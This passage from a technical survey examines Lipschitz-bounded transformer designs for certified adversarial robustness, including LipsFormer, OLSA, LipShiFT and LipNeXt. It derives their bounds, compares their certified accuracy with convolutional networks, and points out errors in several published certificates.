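Keys and values have the same form as $q_i$, with their own matrices. The number $\tau$ controls how strongly similar tokens attract weight, and $\nu$ scales the output. Every score is $\tau$ times a cosine, apart from the small effect of $\epsilon$, so it lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. The output for any token has length at most $\nu$. Normalizing the values is essential to making attention Lipschitz. The second version of the Swin Transformer, a widely used vision transformer, also computes scores from cosines but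 does not normalize the values, and Qi and colleagues point out that this makes it non-Lipschitz.

For one head and $N$ tokens, their l2 bound is

$$2\nu\epsilon^{-1/2}\big(N(N-1)\,\tau\|W_K\| + (N-1)\,\tau\|W_Q\| + N\|W_V\|\big).$$

Ye and colleagues tuned this layer for a comparison and chose $\nu = 1$, $\tau = 12$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. With those settings, 196 tokens and spectral norms of 1, the bound is about 9.2 billion.

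Most of that is slack. The proof gives each factor its worst value separately. It also bounds one output token at a time, as one would for the l-infinity norm, and skips the step that combines the tokens in l2. A direct argument repairs both. When the scores change, a token's output moves by $\nu$ times the covariance, under the attention weights, between the values and the change in scores. The values have length at most 1, so their spread is at most 1. Adding up the effects of queries, keys and values over all tokens gives

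$$\nu\epsilon^{-1/2}\left(\tau\|W_Q\| + \tau\sqrt{N/2}\,\|W_K\| + \sqrt{N}\,\|W_V\|\right),$$

which is about 1.4 million for the same settings. The published bound is therefore valid, only very loose.

No proof can bring the Lipschitz constant below the function's steepest rate of change, which is large. With the tokens 0, 100 and −100 again and all weight matrices equal to 1, the first output changes with the first token at the rate $\nu\epsilon^{-1/2}(1+2\tau)/3$, or about 83,000, compared with 6,667 for dot products. Moving that token from 0 to 0.0001 moves its output from 0 to 0.98. Cosine attention stops the rate from growing as the outer tokens move apart, but it divides by a length that can be close to zero, so only $\epsilon$ limits the rate. Layer normalization had the same fault, which CenterNorm removed.

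A larger $\epsilon$ would lower the tighter bound a great deal, to about 145 for 196 tokens with $\epsilon = 1$. This is similar to the bound of 189 for one head of L2 attention. However, queries, keys and values much shorter than 1 would then shrink towards zero, so the scores would no longer be cosines and the layer would respond weakly to them.

### From one block to the network

The other two changes concern the linear layers and the residual connections. Spectral initialization divides each starting weight matrix by its largest singular value, so that every linear map begins with a constant of 1. The weighted shortcut replaces $x + f(x)$ with

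$$x + \alpha \odot f(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a learned vector with small starting values. If $f$ has a constant of $K$, the sum has a constant of at most $1 + K\max|\alpha|$.

A LipsFormer block applies three such branches in a row: a group of small convolutions, the cosine attention and the feed-forward layers. Apart from CenterNorm's factor, its bound is

$$(1 + \alpha K_{\text{conv}})(1 + \alpha K_{\text{att}})(1 + \alpha K_{\text{ff}}).$$

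With all three constants at 1, ordinary shortcuts ($\alpha = 1$) give a block bound of 8 and $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 1.73. Over 25 blocks these grow to $3.8 \times 10^{22}$ and about 870,000. To stop the growth, Qi and colleagues tie $\alpha$ to the depth. If a network has $M$ branches in all, $\alpha = 1/M$ and no branch has a constant above $\kappa$, then

$$L \le \left(1 + \frac{\kappa}{M}\right)^M \le e^\kappa.$$

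For 75 branches with $\kappa = 1$, this bound is 2.7. It no longer depends on depth, so it avoids the factor of $2^{24}$ that arises in an ordinary twelve-layer transformer. It is still exponential in the Lipschitz constant $\kappa$ of the worst branch, so $\kappa = 10$ gives 22,000.

The bound applies to the network at the start of training. The optimizer then changes the weight matrices freely, and the average size of $\alpha$ grows before it levels off. Qi and colleagues note that one could keep these parameters within fixed ranges throughout training, but they do not report a bound for any trained model. They also credit DropPath, which randomly skips branches during training, with lowering the Lipschitz constant, but this cannot help a certificate because the finished classifier uses every branch.

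### ImageNet results

LipsFormer trains without warmup and slightly improves on the models it modifies. Built on the smallest Swin Transformer, it reaches 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.3% for the original. On the smallest CSwin Transformer, which computes attention in cross-shaped windows, it reaches 83.5%, compared with 82.7%. The larger versions gain between 0.2 and 0.5 points.

To find out which changes mattered, Qi and colleagues altered one part at a time in the small CSwin version and trained each variant for 100 epochs without warmup.

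| Variant | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full LipsFormer | 81.6 |
| Layer normalization instead of CenterNorm | Did not converge |
| No normalization | 80.3 |
| Dot-product attention | Diverged |
| L2 attention | 81.3 |
| Standard (Xavier) initialization | 81.6 |
| Shortcut weights starting at 0.4 | Diverged |
| No convolutions | 80.7 |

Putting back either of the two non-Lipschitz parts made training fail, which supports the claim about stability. The evidence for the rest of the theory is weaker. Spectral initialization, which supplies the constant of 1 that the network bound relies on, made no difference to accuracy. The added convolutions raised accuracy by 0.9 points, about as much as the whole gain over the small CSwin model, so Lipschitz continuity may explain little of the improvement over the baselines.

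Qi and colleagues report no certified accuracy and do not test their models against attacks. In principle, one could compute a Lipschitz bound for their models and combine it with the classification margins to certify robustness, but the training neither keeps that bound small nor encourages margins large enough for a useful certificate.

### One-Lipschitz self-attention

Xu and colleagues submitted OLSA (One-Lipschitz Self-Attention) to ICLR 2023, where *LipsFormer* appeared. OLSA first makes all the linear maps in the attention layer orthogonal. The query, key and value maps of a multi-head layer usually reduce the token's dimension, so they can only be semi-orthogonal, discarding some directions and preserving lengths in the rest. Their Lipschitz constant is still exactly 1.

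The advantage over spectral initialization is that orthogonality can hold throughout training. Luo and colleagues describe several constructions, among them the Cayley transform. It takes any square matrix $W$, forms $B = W - W^\top$ and computes

$$\left(I + \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)\left(I - \tfrac{1}{2}B\right)^{-1}.$$

The result is orthogonal for any $W$, so the optimizer can change $W$ without restriction. For example, if $B$ is a 2 × 2 matrix with zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries −2 and 2, the result is a 90-degree rotation.

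Orthogonal weights alone cannot give attention a constant of 1. The counterexample with three tokens sets all weights to 1, and a 1 × 1 matrix containing 1 is orthogonal, yet the rate of change still has no limit. The second step of OLSA therefore has to deal with the softmax. A token's output is a weighted average $\sum_j p_j v_j$, and to first order a small change in the input moves it by at most

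$$\sum_j |\Delta p_j|\,\|v_j\| + \sum_j p_j\,\|\Delta v_j\|.$$

The second sum adds no amplification, because orthogonal maps do not enlarge changes in the values and the weights add up to 1. The first sum depends on how fast each softmax weight can change and on the length of the value it multiplies. Xu and colleagues bound the Lipschitz constant of each softmax element separately and take a weighted sum of these bounds to get one for the layer. Any such bound is finite only if the layer also limits the lengths of the tokens or how the scores grow with them.

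Certification then takes little compute, as with other methods that use a global Lipschitz constant. Xu and colleagues tested OLSA on language tasks, using the l2 norm to measure perturbations to word embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model.

| Task | Model | Certified radius, OLSA | Earlier certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 3-layer transformer | 1.733 | 0.061 |
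| SST, sentiment of film reviews | 3-layer transformer | 0.979 | 0.110 |
| QQP, detecting duplicate questions | Classifier on top of BERT | 0.368 | 0.071 |

OLSA's radii are 5 to 28 times those of the earlier methods in the same embedding space, so it has the stronger certificates of the two 2023 designs. A radius of 1.733 in embedding space has no fixed relation to a radius in pixel values, because scaling all embeddings by ten and adjusting the first layer to match would increase the radius tenfold without changing any prediction. In the BERT experiment, the certificate covers changes to the vectors that BERT passes to the OLSA classifier. BERT itself has no Lipschitz bound, so a small change to its input could produce a large change in those vectors. The best test of OLSA on images is a comparison with a convolutional network trained in the same way.

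### Penalties on sensitivity

A larger group of methods leaves the architecture mostly unchanged and trains it to be less sensitive. Some papers in this group prove Lipschitz bounds, so they are easy to confuse with certified training, but they use the bounds to choose a penalty or a rescaling and then measure something other than certified robustness.

SpecFormer adds a penalty on the largest singular values of the query, key and value matrices in each attention layer. Hu, Zheng and colleagues motivate it with a bound on dot-product attention near an input $X_0$, valid within distance $\delta_0$:

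$$N(N+1)\,(\|X_0\|_F + \delta_0)^2\,\|W_V\|\,\big(\|W_Q\|\|W_K\| + 1\big),$$

where $\|X_0\|_F$ is the length of all the tokens taken together as one vector. It covers a whole ball, so it could in principle support a certificate. For 196 normalized tokens of 768 numbers and spectral norms of 1, however, it is above $10^{10}$. As a guide to training it works better. With ordinary training, Hu, Zheng and colleagues report accuracy gains of 2.79 and 2.89 points under two standard attacks, FGSM and PGD. FGSM changes every pixel by the full permitted amount in the direction that raises the loss, and PGD takes several smaller steps. The method estimates singular values with the power method, which is acceptable in a penalty though unsafe in a certificate.

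LRFormer, the method of Ye and colleagues, aims instead to stop transformers from being overconfident. It scores tokens by distance, as L2 attention does, and divides the scores by a measure of the size of the queries and inputs. On CIFAR-100 with the same backbone, its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.018, compared with 0.028 for cosine attention, 0.048 for L2 attention and 0.066 for dot products. Ye and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so the results are evidence that limiting sensitivity improves confidence estimates, but little evidence about empirical or certified robustness.

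Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, penalize sensitivity entry by entry. They use interval arithmetic to bound the partial derivative of each entry of an attention layer's output with respect to each entry of its input, and they add the sum of these bounds to the training loss. On CIFAR-10, a small vision transformer trained this way kept 48.3% accuracy under a two-step PGD attack with an l-infinity radius of 8/255, compared with 22.4% for the ordinary model. Accuracy without an attack fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. A two-step attack is weak, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower.

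The certified accuracies reported for ART on text do not meet the definition of a certificate. The formula for the radius requires the predicted class's score to fall by less than the margin, but it leaves out any rise in a rival's score, which the standard formula covers with its factor of $\sqrt{2}$ or 2. The proof also needs the gradient at an unknown point between the original and perturbed inputs, while the formula uses the gradient at the original input, and the experiments approximate the sensitivity term. The reported percentages count every stable prediction, right or wrong. On IMDB film reviews, the "certified accuracy" at a radius of 0.1 is 99.4%, although the model classifies only 91.9% of the reviews correctly.

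### What a finite bound buys

Bouri and colleagues also trained several of the Lipschitz designs themselves, and they tested LipsFormer against attacks, which its own paper does not do. The table shows the accuracy of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

| Model | No attack (%) | FGSM (%) | Two-step PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 87.1 | 45.6 | 22.4 |
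| L2 attention | 79.7 | 40.0 | 13.4 |
| LipsFormer | 71.1 | 31.5 | 4.2 |
| SpecFormer | 88.5 | 50.6 | 29.5 |
| ART | 85.1 | 51.2 | 48.3 |

The two designs with a finite global constant did worse than the ordinary transformer, which has none. Bouri and colleagues may have tuned the competing designs less carefully than their own method. LipsFormer's accuracy of 71.1% without any attack suggests that it was poorly suited to this small dataset. Even so, the result is unsurprising, because a network with a global constant in the millions can still change its prediction abruptly near an ordinary image.

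Certifying a radius of 36/255 with a margin of 0.5 requires a Lipschitz bound of at most about 2.5. Under LipsFormer's formula $e^\kappa$, every branch must then have a constant below about 0.92. For cosine attention over 196 tokens with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and spectral norms of 1, the tighter bound is that low only if $\nu$ is at most about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. No token's output can be longer than $\nu$, so the attention layer would add almost nothing to the tokens. With $\epsilon = 1$, $\nu$ could be about 0.006, which is still too small for the patches to exchange much information.

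## A controlled comparison with a convolutional network

In an appendix to *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues tested OLSA on images by comparing a transformer that uses it with two simpler transformer designs and with LiResNet, their own convolutional network. All four networks had 12 blocks and a width of 256 (256 values at each image position). At an l2 radius of 36/255, the OLSA transformer's certified accuracy was about 10 percentage points below LiResNet's on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Replacing attention with fixed mixing weights closed more than half of that gap.

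### Why ordinary residuals give loose bounds

The $1 + K$ rule for residual connections gives twelve 1-Lipschitz blocks a bound of $2^{12}$, or 4,096, so certifying an image at 36/255 would require a margin of about 818.

Such a bound is usually far too high. If each block $g$ rotates its input by 90 degrees, then $x$ and $g(x)$ are perpendicular, and their sum is only $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as $x$. Twelve blocks therefore magnify a change by a factor of exactly 64, while the product rule gives a bound of 4,096. Averaging $x$ and $g(x)$ instead of adding them lowers the bound to 1. But twelve blocks then shrink every change, and the margins with it, by a factor of 64, so the certified radius is still 64 times smaller than it could be.

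Removing the residual connections would avoid the problem, but they are useful in Lipschitz networks too. Brau and colleagues cite experiments in which residual layers improved performance, and a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

LiResNet keeps the connection and removes the activation from inside it. Its block computes $x + Wx$, where $W$ is a convolution, and applies the activation to the sum. Since

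$$x + Wx = (I + W)x,$$

the block's linear part is a single matrix with Lipschitz constant $\|I + W\|$. Nothing has to be assumed about the directions of $x$ and $Wx$, because the norm of the sum accounts for them. If $W$ rotates its input by 90 degrees and halves it, the general rule gives $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, but $\|I + W\|$ is $\sqrt{1.25}$, about 1.12. Over twelve blocks the two figures become 130 and 3.8. Even 3.8 is too high to certify a margin of 0.5 at 36/255, which takes a constant of about 2.5. Training with the GloRo loss can lower it further, because the loss depends on $\|I + W\|$ itself.

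The linear residual makes a deep stack easy to train at the start, because blocks with small weights pass their input on almost unchanged. It does not enlarge the set of functions the network can represent, since $I + W$ is just another matrix. For a convolution, adding the identity means adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself.

Brau and colleagues recommend computing $\|I + W\|$ with Gram iteration. Unlike the power method, it approaches the norm from above, so it gives a valid upper bound whenever it is stopped.

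There is also a way to keep an activation inside the residual. The CPL layer, which Brau and colleagues describe among several 1-Lipschitz designs, computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top \sigma(Wx + b),$$

where $\sigma$ is ReLU. Its Jacobian is $I - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}W^\top D W$, where $D$ is diagonal with entries of 0 or 1. The eigenvalues of $W^\top D W$ lie between 0 and $\|W\|^2$, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1 and the layer never magnifies a change. The proof requires the second matrix to be the transpose of the first. A transformer's feed-forward block has two independent matrices, and attention has separate queries, keys and values, so neither fits this form without further restrictions.

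### Mixing patches with fixed weights

Attention computes its mixing weights from the image. A spatial MLP learns one weight for every pair of positions and uses the same weights for every image. With one token per row of $X$, it computes

$$X + WX = (I + W)X,$$

where $W$ is an $n \times n$ matrix for $n$ tokens. This is a linear residual across positions, with Lipschitz constant $\|I + W\|$. In the example with tokens $t$, $c$ and $-c$, the first output now changes with $t$ at the rate $1 + W_{11}$, whatever the value of $c$. The product of tokens that made attention unbounded is gone. The cost is that the layer can no longer decide, from the content of an image, which patches should influence each other.

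The same simplification works for the feed-forward block, whose activation otherwise leaves its residual connection with only the $1 + K$ bound. Replacing the block with a single linear map applied to each token separately again gives a constant of the form $\|I + W\|$. This linear residual mixes the channels within each position, while the other mixes positions.

The table gives certified accuracy at 36/255.

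| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with OLSA | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| Spatial MLP | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| Spatial MLP with linear feed-forward block | 63.3 | 36.5 |
| LiResNet | 66.9 | 38.3 |

Each row changes the design a little further, so the gap between the OLSA transformer and LiResNet splits into three steps.

| Step | CIFAR-10 (points) | CIFAR-100 (points) |
|---|---|---|
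| Attention to spatial MLP | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary to linear feed-forward block | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Remaining gap to LiResNet | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Total | 10.3 | 9.9 |

The attention step accounts for 58% of the gap on CIFAR-10 and 54% on CIFAR-100, but it combines two changes. The spatial MLP makes the mixing weights independent of the image, and it allows an exact bound on the residual connection, which a nonlinear attention layer does not. The experiment cannot separate the contributions of these changes to the 6.0 points. A transformer with OLSA and a linear feed-forward block would have helped to show whether each step's contribution depends on the order of the steps.

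The effect of the feed-forward step is less certain. With 10,000 test images, a score near 63% has a standard error of about half a point from the choice of images alone, and Hu, Zou and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated training runs for the transformers. The gain of 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 could therefore be noise. The gain of 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 is probably real, as is the effect of the attention step on both datasets.

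*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) collects published results for other convolutional networks at the same radius. The first GloRo network, from 2021, reached 58.4% on CIFAR-10, higher than the OLSA transformer's score. SLL, a relative of CPL, reached 65.8% on CIFAR-10 and 36.5% on CIFAR-100. The best spatial MLP equals SLL on CIFAR-100 and trails it by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10. These networks differ in size and training, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the attention-free designs were about as good as the convolutional networks of a year or two earlier.

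### Capacity and accumulated looseness

The *Recipe* paper, by largely the same research group, offers two explanations that bear on these results. One is that Lipschitz-constrained networks tend to underfit because they lack capacity, the ability to fit the training data. LiResNet improved little beyond about a dozen blocks and 512 channels, and at that size it still could not overfit the CIFAR-10 training set. A design with enough capacity for ordinary training may therefore have too little under a Lipschitz constraint.

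Hu and colleagues tested the spatial MLP by adding it to a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels. They hoped convolutions would pick up local patterns while the spatial MLP connected distant ones. The baseline's certified accuracy was 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 41.5% on CIFAR-100. Adding eight spatial MLP blocks after the last convolution changed these scores by +0.2 and −0.3 points, and adding one after every convolution changed them by +0.3 and +0.2. Adding eight dense layers near the output instead, each connecting every value to every other, raised the scores by 3.4 and 2.1 points. Hu and colleagues concluded that the spatial MLP may not have enough capacity for certified training.

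The number of weights does not fully explain this. On a 16 × 16 grid of positions, a spatial MLP has 65,536 weights, while a 3 × 3 convolution on 512 channels has 2.4 million. Hu and colleagues also split the channels into as many as 32 groups with separate mixing weights, which would raise the MLP's count to 2.1 million on the same grid, but they found no great difference between the group sizes. Adding a layer to a network that already mixes neighbouring positions is also a different test from replacing the convolutions altogether, as the first comparison did.

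Their other explanation is that small errors in the layers' bounds multiply, so the total error grows with depth. If each bound is 5% too high, the product of twelve is 1.8 times too high and the product of twenty-four is 3.2 times too high. Training then has to shrink the network's real sensitivity to make up for the excess, which leaves less room to separate the classes. Hu and colleagues proposed this to explain why deeper LiResNets stopped improving. The effect should be stronger in a transformer, which has two residual branches per block where LiResNet has one, and especially in one whose attention branch has only the $1 + K$ bound. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because no experiment has measured how loose the four networks' bounds were.

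### Limits of the comparison

A new method is often tested in a larger network than its predecessor, which makes it hard to tell whether the method or the size helped. Giving the networks the same depth and width helps avoid this confusion, but they may still have different numbers of weights, and several other choices may have favoured LiResNet.

The comparison uses a single radius, and rankings can change with the radius. In the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues collected, CPL certifies 64.4% at 36/255 and AOL, another 1-Lipschitz layer, certifies 64.0%. At 108/255, CPL certifies only 33.0% and AOL 49.0%. The transformers' relative performance could also change at larger radii.

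The training recipe also came from the convolutional network, and such choices can affect certified accuracy by as much as the smaller gaps in the comparison. Hu and colleagues kept the same convolutional backbone and data and changed only how they controlled the Lipschitz constants of the added dense layers. Certified accuracy then ranged from 75.4% to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.2% to 50.1% on CIFAR-100. These spreads of 2.7 and 1.9 points are similar to the remaining gaps of 3.6 and 1.8 points between LiResNet and the best spatial MLP. The GloRo penalty also took longer to work on dense layers in their experiment, and dense layers trained with it overtook two of the alternatives only after 300 to 600 epochs. Spatial MLPs and linear feed-forward blocks also use dense matrices, so they might have gained from a longer schedule or from orthogonal weights.

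Training data can matter even more. Hu and colleagues' improved LiResNet reached the 78.1% and 50.1% above when trained on three generated images for every real one, but 69.2% and 39.0% when trained on real images only. These differences of 8.9 and 11.1 points are about as large as the gap between the OLSA transformer and LiResNet. It is unknown whether generated images would help a certified transformer as much.

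Both datasets have only 50,000 training images, all of them small. Ordinary vision transformers also tend to trail convolutional networks when trained from scratch on so little data, because they have to learn that neighbouring patches are related, while a convolution has this built in. Some of the gap may therefore be unrelated to certification. Training the same four designs without a Lipschitz constraint would have separated the two effects. ImageNet would be a better test for attention because it has more and larger training images, but the extra tokens would also make attention harder to bound.

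The comparison also leaves out L2 attention, the distance-based layer of Kim and colleagues, but this probably gave LiResNet little advantage. With 64 tokens and 12 heads, the Lipschitz bound for one such layer was about 35, so dividing the output by the bound would shrink it to less than 3% of its original size. *CertViT* (2023), which presents a method for certifying pretrained transformers, reports that forcing L2 attention to a low Lipschitz constant makes the network hard to train and leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low.

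## Replacing attention with spatial shifts

A spatial MLP mixes patches with one learned weight for every pair of positions, whereas a spatial shift has no weights and just moves some channels of each token to the neighbouring position. LipShiFT and LipNeXt both replace attention with shifts to get certificates. LipShiFT adapts an existing vision transformer, and LipNeXt is a new design with up to two billion parameters.

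### A shift on a small grid

Take nine tokens on a 3 × 3 grid, each with eight channels:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | c |
| d | e | f |
| g | h | i |

The shift leaves channels 1 to 4 in place. It moves channel 5 of every token one position to the right, channel 6 to the left, channel 7 down and channel 8 up. The centre position now holds channels 1 to 4 of e, channel 5 of d, channel 6 of f, channel 7 of b and channel 8 of h. A linear map then combines the eight numbers in each token, so the centre token depends on five patches.

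With circular padding, the shift wraps around at the edge, so the top-left position receives its channel 5 value from c. Zero padding instead puts a 0 there and discards channel 5 of c. A circular shift only reorders numbers, so it preserves the distance between any two inputs and has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A shift with zero padding also has a constant of 1, but it loses some of the signal at every layer.

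With spatial shifts, information travels one step per layer. On a 16 × 16 grid that wraps around at the edges, the furthest position is eight steps across and eight down, so 16 layers can connect every pair of patches, whereas a single attention layer connects them all.

### LipShiFT

*LipShift* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) starts from ShiftViT, a vision transformer that replaces attention with spatial shifts and keeps similar accuracy on ImageNet. It changes ShiftViT's remaining parts because they still had large or infinite Lipschitz constants.

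| Part of ShiftViT | In LipShiFT | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Group normalization | CenterNorm | No division by a standard deviation |
| GELU | MinMax, which sorts channels in pairs | Constant of 1 instead of 1.13 |
| Feed-forward block | Linear residual convolution | $\lVert I+W\rVert$ instead of $1+K$ |
| Adaptive average pooling | Average pooling with a fixed window | A constant that is easy to compute |
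| Standard starting weights | Matrices divided by their largest singular value | Constant of 1 at the start of training |
| Ordinary final layer | Final layer with normalized weights | Better certificates with many classes |
| Dropout and DropPath | Kept, with the network's bound multiplied by 1 minus the dropout rate | A lower bound |

CenterNorm as Qi and colleagues defined it includes a factor of $D/(D-1)$, which makes its Lipschitz constant slightly above 1, and a certificate must account for the excess. Menon and colleagues print the formula without this factor, and without it the largest learned scale is a correct bound. They also call their initial weights orthogonal, but they obtain them by dividing a matrix by its largest singular value, which does not make it orthogonal.

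Training uses the EMMA loss and raises the training radius from 0 to 36/255 over the first two thirds of the epochs. The table compares certified accuracy at 36/255 with two convolutional LiResNets. The later LiResNet, from the *Recipe* paper, adds eight wide dense layers with orthogonal weights near the output.

| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) | Tiny-ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
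| LipShiFT | 49M | 63.2 | 34.1 | 28.1 |
| LipShiFT, with generated images | 49M | 65.2 | 35.8 | Not reported |
| LiResNet, with generated images | 49M | 70.0 | 41.5 | 33.6 |
| Later LiResNet, with generated images | 83M | 78.1 | 50.1 | 37.0 |

LipShiFT trails the earlier LiResNet, a network of its own size with 49 million parameters, by 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on CIFAR-100. It trails the later LiResNet by 12.9 points on CIFAR-10, but that network is larger. Although Menon and colleagues also list it at 49 million parameters, its eight added layers are 2,048 × 2,048 matrices with 34 million weights in total, and *LipNeXt* gives its size as 83 million.

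Generated images help LipShiFT much less than the convolutional network. With three generated images for each real one, LipShiFT gains 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.7 on CIFAR-100, while Hu and colleagues report gains of 8.9 and 11.1 for the later LiResNet. LipShiFT probably has too little capacity to use the extra data, since even its ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only 73.6% with generated images. Larger versions reach higher certified accuracy, but the two largest, with 109 and 195 million parameters, had not converged after 800 epochs.

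### The dropout factor

The last row of the substitution table affects whether the certificates are valid. Dropout sets a random share $p$ of a layer's values to zero at each training step but, like DropPath, is not used in the finished classifier. When Menon and colleagues certify an image, they multiply the network's Lipschitz bound by $1-p$ to compensate for the regularization during training.

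In the usual implementation, including PyTorch's, dropout divides the surviving values by $1-p$ during training and does nothing at inference. Its Lipschitz constant at inference is therefore 1, and the network's bound needs no factor for dropout. A factor of $1-p$ would be right under an older convention, in which the network scales the values by $1-p$ at inference. If the network uses the usual implementation, that factor makes every certified radius too large by a factor of $1/(1-p)$.

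For example, suppose a classifier has one input $x$ and two scores, $x$ and $-x$. At $x = 0.1$ the margin is 0.2 and the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt{2}$, so the formula gives a radius of 0.1, which is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. With $p = 0.6$ the scaled formula gives 0.25. A shift of 0.15 is within that radius, but it can move the input to −0.05, which changes the class.

At a dropout rate of 0.1, a claimed radius of 36/255 guarantees only 32.4/255, and at 0.6 it guarantees only 14.4/255. Menon and colleagues do not report the dropout rate used for their main results, but they varied it from 0.1 to 0.6 in a 21-million-parameter model. The 0.6 rate gave the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest certified accuracy. They attribute this to the scaling, but an invalid scaling factor would also produce this pattern.

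They also attacked their networks with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, the LipShiFT trained on real images kept 65.0% accuracy, which is consistent with its certified accuracy of 63.2%. However, the gap of 1.8 points is unusually small, compared with 4.2 points for the later LiResNet and 6.9 for the convolutional CPL network. Either a very tight bound or inflated radii would explain it. Recomputing the certificates with the full bound would show whether the radii are inflated, and needs only the trained weights. Until someone does this, 63.2% is best treated as an upper limit on what LipShiFT certifies.

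The reported Lipschitz constants, 192 for the CIFAR-10 network and 27 for the Tiny-ImageNet network, do not measure robustness on their own either, because scaling all the scores changes the constant without changing any certified radius. With a constant of 192, certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 requires a score margin of 38.

### Training orthogonal matrices directly

LipNeXt removes the need to estimate a Lipschitz constant by keeping every weight matrix orthogonal. Earlier methods also did this, but they stored an unconstrained matrix and computed an orthogonal one from it on every pass through the network, which slowed training. In the *Recipe* paper, an epoch on CIFAR-10 took 32 seconds with the fastest such method for the dense layers, 38 with the Cayley transform and 51 with the matrix exponential.

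Hu and colleagues instead build the constraint into the optimizer. The orthogonal matrices form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all matrices. An ordinary gradient step from a matrix $X$ goes in a straight line and leaves the surface. A manifold step follows it:

$$X_{\text{new}} = X\exp(A), \qquad A = -\eta\,\frac{X^\top G - G^\top X}{2},$$

where $G$ is the gradient and $\eta$ the step size. The matrix $A$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is $-A$. The transpose of $\exp(A)$ is therefore $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse, so $\exp(A)$ is orthogonal and so is its product with $X$. The subtraction in $A$ removes the part of the gradient that would stretch $X$ and keeps the part that rotates it.

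Computing the exponential takes most of the work in an update. Large networks train with small step sizes, around 0.001, so $A$ is usually tiny and the first terms of the exponential's series are enough. The approximation, FastExp, chooses the number of terms by the Frobenius norm of $A$. It uses $I + A + A^2/2$ when the norm is below 0.05, adds the cubic term up to 0.25 and the fourth-order term up to 1, and computes the full exponential above 1. An update then needs at most five extra matrix multiplications.

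Here is one step with $X = I$, $\eta = 0.01$ and

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The size of $A$ is 0.028, so FastExp uses the shortest series and returns

$$I + A + \tfrac{1}{2}A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9998 & -0.02 \\ 0.02 & 0.9998 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This is almost a rotation by 0.02 radians, but it stretches every vector by a factor of 1.00000002. At the threshold of 0.05, the factor is at most 1.0000002. The shortest series never shrinks a vector, so the errors of successive small steps do not cancel.

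To control this drift, Hu and colleagues reset every singular value of each matrix to 1 at the end of each epoch, which gives the nearest orthogonal matrix. They also adapt Lookahead, which returns to an earlier set of weights every few steps and then moves halfway to the current ones. Averaging two orthogonal matrices directly would break the constraint. For instance, the average of the identity and a 90-degree rotation shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt instead adds up the $A$ matrices since the earlier point and applies half of the total, which is about half of the rotation. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 73.2% to 72.3% without the reset and to 72.4% without Lookahead.

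The published algorithm passes the projected gradient to the optimizer without first multiplying by $X^\top$. This looks like an omission, because the exponential of the result is not orthogonal in general. With the multiplication, the scheme works with Adam, which divides each entry by a running measure of its size. Mirrored entries of a skew-symmetric matrix have the same measure, so the quotient is also skew-symmetric.

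### The LipNeXt block

A depthwise convolution mixes positions within each channel separately, using one small grid of weights, the kernel, per channel. Hu and colleagues prove that with circular padding, such a convolution preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. This makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign, which is why shifts are used.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Suppose a kernel has at least two non-zero weights, and let $a$ and $b$ be the outermost ones, $d$ positions apart. An input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere has length 1, so preserving length requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. An input with two 1s $d$ positions apart has squared length 2. Its output is two copies of the kernel that overlap only where $a$ is added to $b$, so the output's squared length is $2 + 2ab$. Preserving length therefore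 requires $ab = 0$, which is impossible because $a$ and $b$ are both non-zero.

The argument requires an image wide enough that the copies do not also meet on the other side. The printed theorem omits this condition and fails without it. For example, on a ring of three pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves the length of every input. A width of at least $2k-1$ pixels is enough for a kernel of width $k$, so the result holds for 3 × 3 kernels on any realistic grid. It covers only depthwise convolutions, because a convolution that also mixes channels can preserve length in many other ways.

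A LipNeXt block transforms the tokens $X$ into

$$Z = \sigma\!\left(MR^\top\,\mathcal{S}\big(R(X+p)\big) + b\right).$$

1. It adds a learned position value $p$ to each token, the same for all channels.
2. It multiplies each token by an orthogonal matrix $R$, which decides what combination of features each channel carries.
3. The shift $\mathcal{S}$ moves a quarter of the channels, one sixteenth in each direction.
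4. It undoes $R$ by multiplying by $R^\top$, then multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix $M$ and adds a constant $b$.
5. It applies the activation $\sigma$.

Without $R$, every block would shift the same fixed channels. The block has no residual connection, so its bound does not include the factor $1+K$ that inflates the bounds of ordinary transformers.

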